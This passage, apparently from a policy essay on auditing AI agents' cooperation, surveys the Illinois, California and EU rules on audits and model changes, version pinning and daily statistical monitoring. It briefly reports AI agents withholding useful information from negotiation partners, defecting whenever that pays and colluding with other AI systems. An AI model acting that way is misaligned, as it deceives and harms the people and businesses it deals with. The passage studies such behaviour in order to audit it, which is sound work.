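
A fine deters only an agent that responds to it sensibly. A model whose cooperation depends on the size of the numbers might react differently to a fine of 8 dollars and one of 800 cents. Even with sanctions in place, an auditor therefore still has to test whether the agent responds to penalties in any wording and any unit, rather than whether it cooperates without them.

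Rules that make a harmful action impossible avoid this problem. An escrow account can hold the buyer's money until the goods arrive, and a spending limit can block a purchase. Both would work equally well with an agent that always defects. However, such rules cover only actions that someone foresaw and can verify. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, OpenAI's o3 withheld useful information, and it is much harder to write a rule against that. Anyone who relies on rules alone has to accept such losses or limit agents to dealings simple enough for a contract to cover completely.

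### What current law requires

None of the laws discussed here requires anyone to test whether an AI agent cooperates. They do require or prepare for audits, and some have rules about changes to a model.

Illinois goes furthest in requiring audits. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the state's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the act. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), contrasts this with California's and New York's earlier laws and parts of the EU's AI Act, which mainly require developers to assess and disclose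 risks themselves.

The act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes theft by false pretense among those crimes. The act could therefore cover an agent that swindled its partners, but only at that scale, and it would not cover one that merely defected whenever it benefited from doing so.

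The same text requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in that report. The developer's own safety framework describes how it decides whether a change is substantial. Independent audits take place at set intervals rather than with each release, so a version could be released and withdrawn between two audits.

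California passed two related laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set out, by 2028, how auditors can become designated "independent verification organizations". Applicants must describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, so one could propose cooperation games. But the law does not require developers or users of AI to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant to the case but not conclusive, which is a sensible weight to give this kind of certificate.

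The other law, in the text given by CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates the auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Their reports must give the scope and results, and list any matters within the scope that they did not assess and any important gaps in their access. Ye and colleagues ask for much the same in their audit card. The law gives auditors 90 days to update their registration details after a change, but it does not require a new audit when a model changes.

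In the regulatory news service MLex (2026), the policy analyst Justine Gluck calls the Californian laws a first step towards audit requirements.

The EU's AI Act has the clearest rule on re-testing. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers of high-risk systems to complete a conformity assessment before selling them, and a new one after any substantial modification. A modification is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance and the original assessment did not foresee it. High-risk systems must also perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring but not ordinary commercial negotiation, so these duties would not cover most purchasing agents even once they apply. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is more relevant here because it lists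 collusion with other AI systems among the tendencies that can create systemic risk.

Standards don't yet cover these dispositions. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and SB 813 sets up working groups to help identify them. Organisations can already get a certificate for how they manage AI under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. That certificate covers policies and procedures, so a company could hold it even if its agents defected in every negotiation.

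Affonso writes that no current deployment framework tracks or guarantees the stability of these dispositions across versions. He also warns that a scheme based on capability benchmarks would not show whether an agent cooperates. The laws above are largely consistent with his view. Changing a model can trigger the Illinois and EU rules, but a drop in cooperation from 50% to 6%, like that between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, would not by itself do so.

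### Silent updates and retired versions

A certificate for a product name is of little use, because the developer can put a different model behind the same name. The usual remedy is version pinning, in which the customer's software requests one dated release. This prevents unannounced switches to a new release, but it may not be enough, since the answers of a fixed release of GPT-4o to a moral question changed within nine days.

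A company can watch for such shifts by repeating a small test every day. Suppose an agent cooperates 80% of the time in a fixed single-round game, and the company runs 100 independent games a day and raises an alarm at 73 or fewer cooperative choices. A fall to 60% would almost certainly trigger the alarm on the first day. A fall to 75% would trigger it on only 36% of days, but the chance of at least one alarm within a week would be about 95%. If the rate stayed at 80%, there would still be a false alarm about every 18 days. After any alarm, the company can run a larger test, and the certificate should lapse if that test confirms the shift.

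Developers eventually retire old releases, and customers then have to move to a model that the certificate does not cover. Results for the old version are a poor guide to the new one, as the changes within OpenAI's and Google's product lines show. Customers therefore need to audit the new model while the old one is still available.

While the old and new model versions are both available, an operator could give them the same live prompts and act only on the old version's choices. This is an easy way to find where the two disagree, but it cannot show how a different choice would affect the rest of a negotiation, because the partner keeps responding to the old version. Measuring that effect requires complete games with the new version.

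A company that runs an open model on its own machines can keep the same version indefinitely, but it then misses later security fixes, and its agent can still play differently with a new partner. A certificate that names a set of partners expires when any of them changes version. If a company and its five suppliers each change models once a year, at unrelated times, one of the six will change about every nine weeks on average.
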